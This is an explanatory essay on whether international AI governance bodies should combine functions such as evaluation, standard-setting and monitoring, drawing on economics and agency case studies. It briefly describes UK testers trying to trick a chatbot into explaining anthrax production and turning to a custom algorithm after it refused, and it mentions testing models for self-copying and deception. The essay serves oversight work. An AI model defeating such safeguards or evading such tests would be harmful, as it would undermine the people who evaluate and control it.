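# Combining or Separating the Functions of International AI Governance Bodies

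## Which functions are at issue, and what does combining them mean?

International AI governance consists of the rules, agreements and organisations through which states deal with artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies build and people use almost everywhere. Various organisations each do some of the work, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that has issued principles for AI, but there is no world regulator. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, and many proposals for new bodies have followed. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals and found most of them vague about what the new institution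 would need to work.

These proposals usually give the new body several functions. A function is a distinct job in governing AI, such as writing standards or checking compliance. Bundling means giving two or more functions to one organisation.

### Eight functions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed eight functions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, and writers on the subject still use that list. (Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that some of the proposed bodies would oversee.) Four of the functions concern research and the spread of the technology, and four concern rules.

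The first function in the research half is AI safety research, the study of how models fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. They agreed to create a public repository that could hold benchmarks, stress test results, and protocols for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The second function is building consensus on opportunities and risks. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to do this, and UN India reported that its 40 experts are tasked with replacing hype and fear with shared evidence. The third function is developing frontier AI, for which the examples are proposals. Philipp Slusallek, a German computer scientist, has called for a "CERN for AI",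 named after the European particle physics laboratory. The fourth function is distributing AI and enabling access to it. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 suggested shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which AI models run, so that every country would have basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

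Among the functions that concern rules, Ho and colleagues list setting safety norms and standards first. The ITU took on part of this function in July 2026, when it announced a focus group on keeping AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) identifiable and under human control, according to Constantin's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026). Countries may need help meeting a standard, so supporting implementation is a separate function. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to narrow the gap in countries' ability to manage AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

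The next function is monitoring compliance, which can range from asking developers to report their own training runs to inspecting their buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that auditors visit data centres to check that nobody has tampered with monitoring features on the chips. The last function is controlling inputs, meaning the chips, data and models from which someone could build a dangerous system. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already do some of this without an international body by restricting sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

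The list needs a few additions to cover the whole debate. It has no separate entry for testing, which Ho and colleagues place partly under safety research and partly under monitoring, where they group evaluations with audits and licences. Here, an assessment is a summary of the scientific evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, such as those the UN panel produces, while an evaluation is a test of a particular model or system. Much of the public-sector expertise in evaluation is in AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, although some of these institutes now use other names.

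Enforcement, or imposing consequences on those who break the rules, is also missing as a separate item, even though Ho and colleagues title the second half of their list "International Rulemaking and Enforcement". Monitoring only means finding out whether states or companies keep to what they agreed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "verification" in much the same sense, to mean giving one party more confidence that another is following the rules, and treats enforcement as a different part of an agreement. Monitoring and enforcement can be done by different actors. Ho and colleagues imagine an international body that certifies countries, while states refuse AI imports from countries without a certificate, much as they close their airspace to flights from places without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization.

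Standard-setting means writing the requirements that developers or states should meet, and implementation support is the money, training or advice that helps states meet them. Promotion means encouraging the use of a technology and widening access to it. A body has a dual mandate if it has a legal duty both to promote a technology and to control it. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

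### Four model institutions

Ho and colleagues did not propose eight organisations. They sorted the functions into four model institutions.

| Model institution | Functions | Existing bodies like it | Difficulties that Ho and colleagues foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Building consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Political pressure; little research on future risks |
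| AI Safety Project | Safety research | CERN; ITER, the nuclear fusion project | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from those companies |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing frontier AI; distributing access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading technology that is also dangerous; poor infrastructure and training in the countries it serves |
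| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards; implementation support; possibly monitoring; control of inputs | International Civil Aviation Organization; Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering | Persuading states to join; fast-changing risks; deciding which systems to cover |

They justify this grouping by saying that the models show "internal synergies" and have precedents in existing organisations. They do not explain each synergy, but much of the logic is visible in how they match functions to objectives. They ask whether each function helps to spread beneficial technology, harmonise regulation, keep development and use safe, or manage geopolitical risk. For both standard-setting and implementation support, they answer yes on harmonising regulation and safety, and no on the other two. This makes sense, since a standard does little for a country without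 the staff to apply it. Their answers for developing AI and distributing it are also nearly the same.

The Governance Organization combines two pairs of functions whose purposes only partly overlap. The first pair is setting standards and helping to implement them, and the second is monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. Both functions in the second pair address geopolitical risk and may improve safety, but neither serves harmonisation. This difference in purpose may be why Ho and colleagues say firmly that the organization would set standards and help with implementation, but only that it "may also" monitor compliance. They add that states may be harder to persuade the more intrusive the monitoring is.

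They write that their list of functions is not exhaustive, and they leave open "whether other groupings of institutional functions would be more effective". They sketch a few other groupings. They call the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pairing, because a body that summarises research could expand into doing it, and a research body could take on the summarising. The Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and could grow into the Safety Project.

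Other writers divide the work differently. Maas and Villalobos use seven models, which treat political consensus-building, emergency response and enforcement separately. They also suggest hybrids, such as an "integrated regulator" that would both coordinate national policies and verify compliance. Existing organisations do not settle which functions belong together either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many researchers think it inappropriate to copy any single one of them. Any count of functions is therefore somewhat imprecise. Ho and colleagues, for instance, treat IAEA-style inspection as monitoring, while Maas and Villalobos discuss it under enforcement. Whether a body "combines" two functions depends partly on how finely one divides the work.

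### Many issues or many jobs

People often confuse how many subjects an AI governance body should cover with how many kinds of work it should do on them.

Centralisation concerns the number of subjects a body covers. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define it as the degree to which the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues sits under a single institution. A highly centralised body might deal with autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, surveillance and the automation of jobs. They stress that centralisation comes in degrees. Trade is highly, though not entirely, centralised under the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. Bundling concerns the kinds of work a body does, so a highly centralised body may do few kinds of work, and a body that does many kinds may cover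 few subjects.

The UN's Scientific Panel covers a broad range of issues but has few functions. In June 2026 it warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through people who misuse it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In November it published a brief on, among other things, the value of testing AI systems in a country's own languages. In both cases the Panel supplied evidence. It does not write binding rules or inspect anyone.

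The International AI Agency proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is the reverse case. It would deal only with frontier AI, but it would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to the technology. The plan is to build up to this in stages, starting with evaluations by national AI safety institutes and a network to link them, then common safeguards, then monitoring and trial audits of data centres. (The ITU's focus group on agents is narrow on both measures, with one subject and one kind of work.)

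The distinction matters because an argument about issues does not automatically apply to functions. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate organisations must each hire scarce machine-learning experts, while a central one can achieve economies of scale, where doing more of the same work lowers the cost of each piece. The corresponding argument for bundling functions needs economies of scope, where one body does two different jobs more cheaply than two bodies would. For example, a team that tests models might already know most of what it needs to draft a testing standard. Whether it does depends on those two jobs, not on how many AI issues the body covers.

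Cihon and colleagues warn that when a central institution handles many issues, a failure is likely to be more severe. The nearest equivalent for functions is political exposure, the risk that anger at one of a body's functions damages its other functions, its funding or its membership. For example, a state that resents an inspection might stop paying for the training programme. Combining functions can also produce mission conflict, where doing one job well makes a body do another worse. Capture, where the companies or states that a public body should oversee steer it instead, is a danger whether functions are combined or separate, though perhaps not an equal one.

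### From a single body to a network

Many arrangements are possible between full bundling and full separation. At one extreme, a single organisation would do nearly everything. Some proposals for joint AI development come close to this, since the organisation would build advanced AI and also have powers to keep everyone else from building it. Maas and Villalobos trace the idea to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over nuclear activities.

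Internal separation is a less drastic design, in which rules keep the staff, budgets, leadership or information of two functions apart within one organisation. Under loose rules, two departments might share a director and a budget but not confidential files. Under strict rules, they might share little more than a building and a name. Ho and colleagues want something similar for their Commission, even though it has only one main function. They want a clear buffer between the experts who write its findings and the policymakers who act for their states.

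The line between such a design and separate bodies is not always clear. The UN gives the evidence work to its Scientific Panel and the political discussion to its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from and the Dialogue gives every country a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This arrangement is one body with separated parts if the UN counts as the body, or two bodies if the Panel and the Dialogue are counted separately. Asking who appoints the staff, who controls the money and who sees the information is probably more useful than arguing over the label.

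In a more separated arrangement, the functions belong to different organisations that work together. Maas and Villalobos raise the possibility of one new institution that would orchestrate the AI work of many others without taking it over. A network can also work without a strong centre, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does. The Paris signatories recognised that this network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare across countries.

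Having many bodies does not guarantee this kind of coordination. Cihon and colleagues use "fragmentation" to mean a patchwork of organisations that work on one issue area but differ in scope, membership and often rules. They use "regime complex" to mean three or more sets of international rules and institutions on a common issue that have overlapping members and interfere with each other. They expect some fragmentation in any world without a global government, so even a strong new AI agency would exist alongside other organisations working on AI.

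### Why the choice is open in late 2026

Governments are now making some of these decisions. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China says will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, a group of leaders asked UN members in September to explore a new international institution. The Paris signatories were more cautious in November. On incident reporting, they agreed to explore whether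 a cooperation mechanism would help. Two weeks later, at the Barbados summit, Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. His list of what it should include, as reported by allAfrica, covers shared safety measures, testing and standards; transparency; independent oversight of advanced models; and support for countries that need it, but does not assign any of these jobs to a particular organisation.

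## What does a body gain by doing several jobs?

The usual case for giving one AI body several functions is that it would cost less than several bodies and would learn more. Economists have a measure for the cost part of this claim, which comes from the work of Panzar and Willig, including *Economies of scope* (1981):

S = [C(A) + C(B) − C(A,B)] / C(A,B)

Here A and B are fixed amounts of two jobs, such as testing 20 models a year and keeping one safety standard up to date. C(A) and C(B) are the yearly costs of two separate bodies that each do one of the jobs, and C(A,B) is the yearly cost of one body that does the same amounts of both. The top of the fraction is the money that merging saves, so S is that saving as a share of the merged body's costs. If S is above zero, there are economies of scope, and if it is below zero, the merged body costs more than the two separate ones.

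Economies of scale do not count towards S. One large testing body might well be cheaper to run than ten small ones, but that saving is not a reason to have it write standards as well.

### An invented example

Suppose that three separate bodies would spend 60 million dollars a year on evaluation, 25 million on standard-setting and 50 million on monitoring, a total of 135 million, and that one organisation could do all three jobs for 105 million. (These figures are invented.) For more than two jobs, S is the sum of the separate costs minus the joint cost, divided by the joint cost. Here it is (135 − 105) / 105, or about 0.29, which looks like a good argument for merging.

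But suppose most of the saving comes from a secure laboratory, where evaluators test models and monitors examine confidential evidence from developers. The three bodies could stay separate and share one laboratory by contract. If they then cost 110 million in total, sharing the laboratory saves 25 of the 30 million, and merging would save only the other 5 million. Measured against the 110 million, S is about 0.05.

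A merged body should be compared with separate bodies that cooperate as well as they reasonably can. The first calculation instead compared it with three bodies that never cooperate, an arrangement hardly anyone proposes. The comparison should also include the time and money needed to create the merged body, which the formula leaves out. Cihon and colleagues point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A saving of 5 million a year may not justify a similar delay.

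There are also partial mergers. Suppose a body that did only evaluation and monitoring would cost 75 million.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Yearly cost, millions | Saving, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Three bodies that do not cooperate | 135 | 0 |
| Three bodies that share a laboratory by contract | 110 | 25 |
| One body for all three jobs | 105 | 30 |
| One body for evaluation and monitoring, another for standards | 100 | 35 |

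The partial merger is now the cheapest option, even though S for the full merger is still 0.29. Mintz's *A Note on Multiproduct Economies of Scale and Economies of Scope* distinguishes "strong" economies of scope, the saving from doing everything together instead of everything apart, from "incremental" ones, the saving from adding one more job to a body that already does the others. A body can have strong economies of scope without incremental ones, for instance because its managers are bad at running one of the jobs.

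Whether combining jobs saves money can also depend on the body's size. Mintz gives a numerical example in which three products cost 3 to make separately and about 2.6 to make together. When every output doubles, making them separately costs 6 and making them together costs 7. The example is constructed, but it is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from pilot projects, because a small AI body might save money by combining three jobs and lose that saving as it grows.

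Nobody can fill in these numbers for a real international AI body, because none yet does all three jobs. We can still ask where the savings would come from and which of them a contract could also provide.

### Experts and secure facilities

The most obvious gain comes from using the same people for several jobs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. This work requires people who can break a model's safeguards and people who can recognise a dangerous answer. It may also require secret information. When the British government founded the institute in 2023, it argued that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because the evaluators need very sensitive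 knowledge.

Few people have these skills, and AI companies pay them more than governments do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the UK institute's technical staff its most critical asset.

A body that combines functions could use the same expertise for several jobs. For example, a biological weapons specialist who designs a test for a new model learns in the process which safeguards fail and how much effort it takes to defeat them. Someone writing a standard for safeguards needs the same knowledge, as does a monitor judging whether a developer's own tests were serious. Separate bodies would each have to find or train such a specialist, while a combined body would have to do so only once. It could also save money by sharing a secure laboratory across functions if the evaluators would otherwise leave it empty for part of the week.

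However, a specialist who uses the same knowledge in two jobs still has to divide their time between them. If testing already fills the week, the combined body has to hire a second specialist anyway, or test less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to take on more work in some areas, such as helping British testing firms become trusted providers, but they similarly warn against overstretching its technical staff by, for example, making it a research funder. The saving is probably largest when two jobs need the same knowledge at different times. For example, testing is busiest just before a company releases a model, whereas a body can usually choose when to revise a standard.

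### What one job teaches another

The formula measures the cost of a fixed amount and quality of work, so it would not capture some of the gain. If the jobs inform each other, the work may improve while the budget stays the same.

Test results could improve a standard. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, according to a commentary from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. OpenAI fixed all of them before release. Those fixes made one model safer, but a standard-setter who knew the details could require every developer to check for the same weaknesses.

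A published summary might say that a safeguard failed, but the person drafting the standard also wants to know how the attack worked, how long it took, and whether the repair held up against small variations of the attack. Often the drafter only discovers which of these facts matters while drafting. The drafter can ask a tester in the same organisation directly, but each new question to another organisation may need a new permission. Know-how is therefore harder to share by contract than a laboratory, because the parties can describe a laboratory in advance but may not know what they will need to ask.

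Inspections could improve assessment in a similar way. A scientific assessment mostly summarises existing research, some of which comes from the developers themselves. An inspector can find out whether the safeguards in a developer's paper are actually running. If inspectors repeatedly found that companies switched them off for internal use, the assessors should raise their estimate of the risk. (In aviation, audits feed back into the standards in a comparable way.)

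A body that deals with many companies can also see patterns that no single company can. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) notes that competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what AI firms tell each other. It suggests that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary and pass on information where appropriate. If the same attack worked on five companies' models, the institute could warn all five without revealing anyone's secrets. A body that only tests models could give this warning, but if it also set rules, it could require companies to defend against the attack.

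### A single point of contact

Cihon and colleagues make the best-known version of the efficiency argument. When many institutions cover related problems, states have to spread their money and staff thinly. They pay to travel to separate meetings and to report to separate secretariats, which duplicate each other's work. Their main example is environmental policy, where hundreds of sometimes overlapping agreements have produced "treaty congestion". This is expensive for rich countries, and poorer ones may be unable to take part fully, so the rules reflect the views of those who could afford to attend. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues already saw the beginnings of this in AI, where simultaneous meetings around the world burdened civil society groups.

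Their argument is about dividing AI by subject, and only part of it applies to dividing it by function. The part about participation applies well. A small country with two officials working on AI has four sets of meetings and four reporting forms whether four organisations cover four subjects or do four jobs on the same subject. Their point about scarce machine-learning experts applies only where the same experts can do both jobs. A specialist in breaking safeguards may be useful to a standards body, but is of little use to a fund that pays for training courses.

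Separate bodies can also give conflicting instructions. Cihon and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons from 1987 to replace the chemicals it was phasing out. These gases are harmless to ozone but warm the climate, and governments took decades to amend the protocol to deal with them. An AI developer could face a similar conflict if one body told it to keep detailed records of dangerous model outputs for inspectors and another told it to delete them for security.

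Developers also have reasons to want one point of contact. According to CEPA, in 2026 Japan was leading a G7 project on AI safety, the EU was hoping its AI Act would become a global benchmark, and the United States was running evaluations through the Commerce Department alongside a classified benchmarking process. CEPA warns that if each government also develops its own standards, companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluations. Each evaluation could mean another negotiation over access and another group of outsiders handling an unreleased model.

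If an international body combined its own functions but national governments carried on as before, much of this burden would remain. Bodies can also reduce it by recognising each other's results. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the UK institute, told CEPA that he doubts any single outside evaluator could set global standards, and according to the commentary, different risks need different expertise. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can copy themselves, and Apollo Research in London concentrates on deceptive behaviour. Developers could have a single point of contact without a merger if one office sent them to the right specialists.

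### Research and evaluation in the AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes come closest to a real test of combining functions in AI, since several of them both study risks and evaluate models. The clearest case is the UK institute, whose founding paper gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and helping information move between companies, governments and the public. The paper gave two reasons for combining evaluation with research. Evaluations may miss what a model can do, so evaluators need research on better tests, and good governance also needs tools that testing alone does not produce.

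The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). HM Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, so it can't be added to the annual figure. Funding technical standards alongside testing suggests that the government sees a link between testing models and deciding what to ask of developers.

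By March 2025 the institute had evaluated 16 models, and CEPA now puts the number at more than 30. The institute has also built Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Inspect is a good example of what combining jobs can produce, because people who run tests every week know what a testing tool needs to do.

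It is harder to say how much of this success comes from combining the two functions, because Britain has no similar body that only tests models to compare the institute with. Bradley attributes the institute's success to early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talent, all of which a body with one function could have had. The institute also does part of its research by giving grants to people who work elsewhere. Inspect supports the case for cooperation as much as the case for merging, since other organisations can use it without joining another body.

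The institute's record shows that one body can do both research and evaluation for three years without obvious damage to either. These were perhaps the easiest two functions to combine. The institute does not regulate companies, certify models as safe or decide on their release, so its researchers and testers rarely have to disappoint a company as an enforcer would. Its experience is therefore weaker support for adding monitoring or enforcement. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop on these institutes. Participants suggested wider roles, including developing standards and coordinating outside testers, and discussed issues such as relations with regulators and the handling of classified material.

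### Can separate bodies cooperate instead?

Separate bodies could instead sign sharing agreements, which seem able to provide most of the same benefits for some kinds of work. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the possibilities for such agreements between the UK institute and the EU AI Office. Both bodies monitor emerging risks and develop evaluations, but only the AI Office can supervise compliance with the EU's AI Act and investigate infringements.

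Thurnherr and colleagues sort the possible joint work into four levels. In collaboration, the two bodies work on a problem together; in coordination, each adapts its work to fit the other's; in communication, they share information without expecting each other to change course; and in separation, each acts alone. They think the two could test models together after release, agree on who evaluates which systems, recognise each other's results and exchange staff. Staff exchanges matter for the argument about scarce experts, because a body can borrow a specialist without merging with the specialist's employer.

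How much the bodies can share often depends on how sensitive the task is. They could share testing tools, but each should run alone any tests that need highly sensitive information or privileged access to a model. They could also share risk estimates, but should withhold those based on companies' confidential data. The bodies can therefore share methods easily, but not the most revealing results, which may be what a standard-setter or monitor most needs.

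This was still mostly a plan. As of March 2025, the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations. There was some precedent, though, because the UK institute had already done joint testing with Japan, Singapore and the United States.

Sharing agreements can fail in a few ways, the most basic of which is secrecy. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend close collaboration when a problem is urgent and involves little sensitive information. These two criteria would conflict if someone discovered a new way to build a weapon with an AI model, because the problem would be both urgent and extremely sensitive. A merged body has an advantage here if its testers and standard-setters already have clearance and use the same secure systems. But merging does not guarantee this advantage, because staff of an international organisation come from many states, and a government that supplies secrets to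 the testing department may forbid it to share them with other departments.

Clearance can also be slow, as it was for the UK institute in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that the White House had asked the two companies not to give the institute new models until US authorities had tested them. The companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The Trump administration reportedly dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days,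 which is a long time for an institute whose main work is testing models before release.

The trouble lay between the institute and the companies' home government, so combining functions would not have prevented it. If the institute had also written standards and monitored compliance, its standard-setters would have waited the same 17 days as its testers. Merging can, however, reduce the number of permissions needed. When testing and standard-setting are separate, the testers may wait for access to the model, and the standard-setters may then wait again for permission to read the results.

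Finally, it may be unclear who has to share what. The UK institute has no legal power to make companies hand over models, and its founding paper made its information-sharing channels voluntary. Voluntary sharing is least reliable after an accident or during a dispute, when a developer or a government has something to lose. A treaty could specify which results one body must send to another, in what form and within how many days. That would reduce the advantage of merging, although the drafters would have to foresee most of what the receiving body will need.

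In the invented example, these failures would raise the 110 million that the cooperating bodies cost. If delays and repeated negotiations added 15 million a year, merging would save 20 million instead of 5 million. The calculation also needs to count against merging any harm that the jobs do to each other within one organisation.

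## Why do different jobs in one body get in each other's way?

Mission conflict can arise even when staff are diligent and honest. One possible cause is that a body has limited time and its funders can see the results of some jobs more easily than others. Another is that officials have to look for evidence against their own case, judge their own work, or upset a client. These causes need different remedies.

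### Unequal rewards

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who decides how to divide their effort among several tasks. Rewards affect both how much people work and which tasks they work on. In one of the paper's examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect whatever the test misses, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

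Suppose, using invented figures, that an office in an AI body has 10 units of effort to divide between publishing standards and searching for hidden risks. Its funders give it a reward of 3 for each unit of effort on standards and 1 for each unit on risks. They may care just as much about the risks, but published standards are easier to count.

| Units on standards | Units on hidden risks | Reward to the office | Public benefit |
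|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last column multiplies the two amounts of effort, which assumes that standards are useless if they miss the main risks and that a list of risks is useless if no standard deals with them. The office does best by ignoring the risks completely, because every unit of effort it moves to them leaves it 2 worse off.

The obvious remedy is to pay 3 for risks as well. However, funders can only do this if they can measure the search, and a risk that nobody found looks much like a risk that does not exist. If they cannot measure it at all, they cannot reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's surprising conclusion is that, when the two tasks draw on the same effort and both matter, the funders should then stop rewarding the measurable task too. More generally, the best rate of reward for the measurable task is:

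α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measurable and the unmeasurable task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and the size of the errors in measuring the first task is σ₁². If the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive, and the reward should be lower the more valuable the unmeasurable task is. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher.

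People on fixed pay still do some work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they will divide it as their employer asks. If the office supplied 6 units of work on fixed pay and split them evenly, the public benefit would be 3 × 3 = 9, which is more than 0 but much less than 25.

Two such offices do better if each takes one job. If both do both jobs on fixed pay, they supply 12 units between them, and the benefit is 6 × 6 = 36. If one does only standards, for strong rewards, and the other does only risks, on fixed pay, the benefit is 10 × 6 = 60. By the same reasoning, Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that each task should have one person responsible for it. The tasks that are easiest to measure should go into one job with strong rewards, and the hardest into another with weaker rewards, even if the two workers are identical.

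They qualify this result by noting that, although the model lets an employer group tasks in any way, in practice an employer cannot always separate producing a lot from producing it well. Their supporting evidence comes from businesses. For example, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically get no performance pay, perhaps because strong rewards would lead them to neglect the long-term value of the business.

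The result is about jobs, so it does not by itself require two organisations. Two departments in one organisation would be enough if the director cannot move staff from the unmeasured job to the measured one whenever the funders complain. This probably requires giving the unmeasured job a protected budget.

### The Forest Service and its timber

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this theory to US government agencies. Congress can raise or cut agencies' budgets, change their powers and call their heads to unpleasant hearings, though it does not pay them by the unit. Biber predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and gets in the way of a more measurable one. This can happen even in an agency that no industry has captured and whose staff want what Congress wants, because Congress cannot be sure that they do and has to judge them by what it can see.

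His main case is the US Forest Service. Congress first told it to protect water supplies and produce timber. In 1960 and 1976, Congress added or spelled out other goals, including recreation, wildlife and scenery. Yet the Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. When biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, the Service was slow to collect information about the bird. In a 1990 survey, its employees said it concentrated heavily on timber.

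Biber gives several reasons why finding better measurements often fails to solve the problem for such an agency. Measurement can be expensive. One researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking a single bird species in a single national forest could cost over a million dollars a year. People may also disagree about what to measure. Estimates of how much federal land in Utah was wild enough to protect ranged from 3.4 million to over 9 million acres. And agencies that pay less than private employers often attract staff by offering a clear mission, so the staff may have little interest in measuring anything else. An AI body that recruited people to break models' safeguards could have this problem if it also had to run training courses.

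Congressional committees and the Reagan administration were pressing the Forest Service to cut more timber, so it is not a clean test of the theory. Biber acknowledges this but thinks the staff's training and outlook had a separate effect. The Service paid more attention to other goals in the later 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had hired people from a wider range of professions.

### Searching for evidence on both sides

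Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, describe a problem that can arise even if an investigator has plenty of time. Suppose a government may loosen a rule, tighten it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence in favour of loosening takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, and the same is true of tightening. (These figures are again invented.) If evidence turns up for only one change, the government makes that change. If it turns up for both or neither, the government leaves the rule alone. The government cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can base rewards only on the final decision.

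A single investigator should not get a reward when the rule stays the same, since they could achieve that by doing nothing. So the government has to reward a change. After one search, the chance of a change is 40%. After two, it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because the second search sometimes finds evidence that cancels out what the first found. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the reward has to be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to cover that search's cost of 1. The government would then expect to pay 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 for two searches that cost 2 in total.

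It is cheaper to use two investigators and reward each only if their own side wins. Each has a 24% chance of winning if they search and no chance if they do not, so a reward of about 4.2 is enough to persuade them to search. The government expects to pay 2 in total, which is exactly what the searches cost. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward for a change would persuade the single investigator to do both, because the second search would not make a change more likely.

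An AI body might face this problem if the same officials had to make the case both for widening access to a technology and for restricting it. (The IAEA's officials, who both promote and police nuclear technology, are in a somewhat similar position.) An official who has found good evidence for one side has a reason to stop looking. In the model, two teams would find out more if each argued for one side.

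But the result depends on how rewards work. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit in advance to paying for outcomes. Kartik and colleagues study experts without such a commitment, and think intuition is a poor guide to whether a biased expert searches harder when facing an opponent. Civil servants rarely get a bonus when their side wins, although it may help their careers. AI companies already have strong reasons to collect evidence of benefits, so a public body that looked mainly for dangers might be the only other advocate needed.

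### Judging one's own work and depending on clients

In self-review, a body judges the results of its own decisions. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which both sets monetary policy and supervises banks. After the financial crisis, critics told Congress that the Federal Reserve might protect struggling banks to hide its own policy mistakes. Its defenders, including its chairman, Ben Bernanke, answered that supervising banks gave it expertise and data that improved its other decisions. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman for supervision to give that job more weight. The critics had shown that supervision failed at some large banks, but not that self-review caused the failure.

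If an AI model meets a safety standard and then causes serious harm, a monitor who investigates may find that the standard was bad. This is harder to report if the monitor's own director approved the standard. A protected reporting line might help, but more time or money would not.

One of a body's jobs can also require it to act against people it depends on. Biber notes that a significant part of the Forest Service's budget historically came from timber sales, so protecting a forest could mean losing money and jobs. In its *Doing Business* ranking, the World Bank judged governments that were also its clients. An AI testing body that relies on companies for voluntary access to their models, as the UK institute does, might hesitate to report those companies for breaking a rule. Giving the body a legal right of access and funding it independently of the companies would reduce this problem,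 even if it kept both jobs.

### When jobs do not conflict

Biber calls two tasks substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. An agency with several complementary tasks should do them better than one with several substitutes. Two jobs should conflict little or not at all if they share a measure of success and serve the same people. For example, writing a testing standard and training governments to use it both succeed when more governments test models properly, and both benefit the same governments. The two teams may still argue about money, but spending on either job serves the shared goal.

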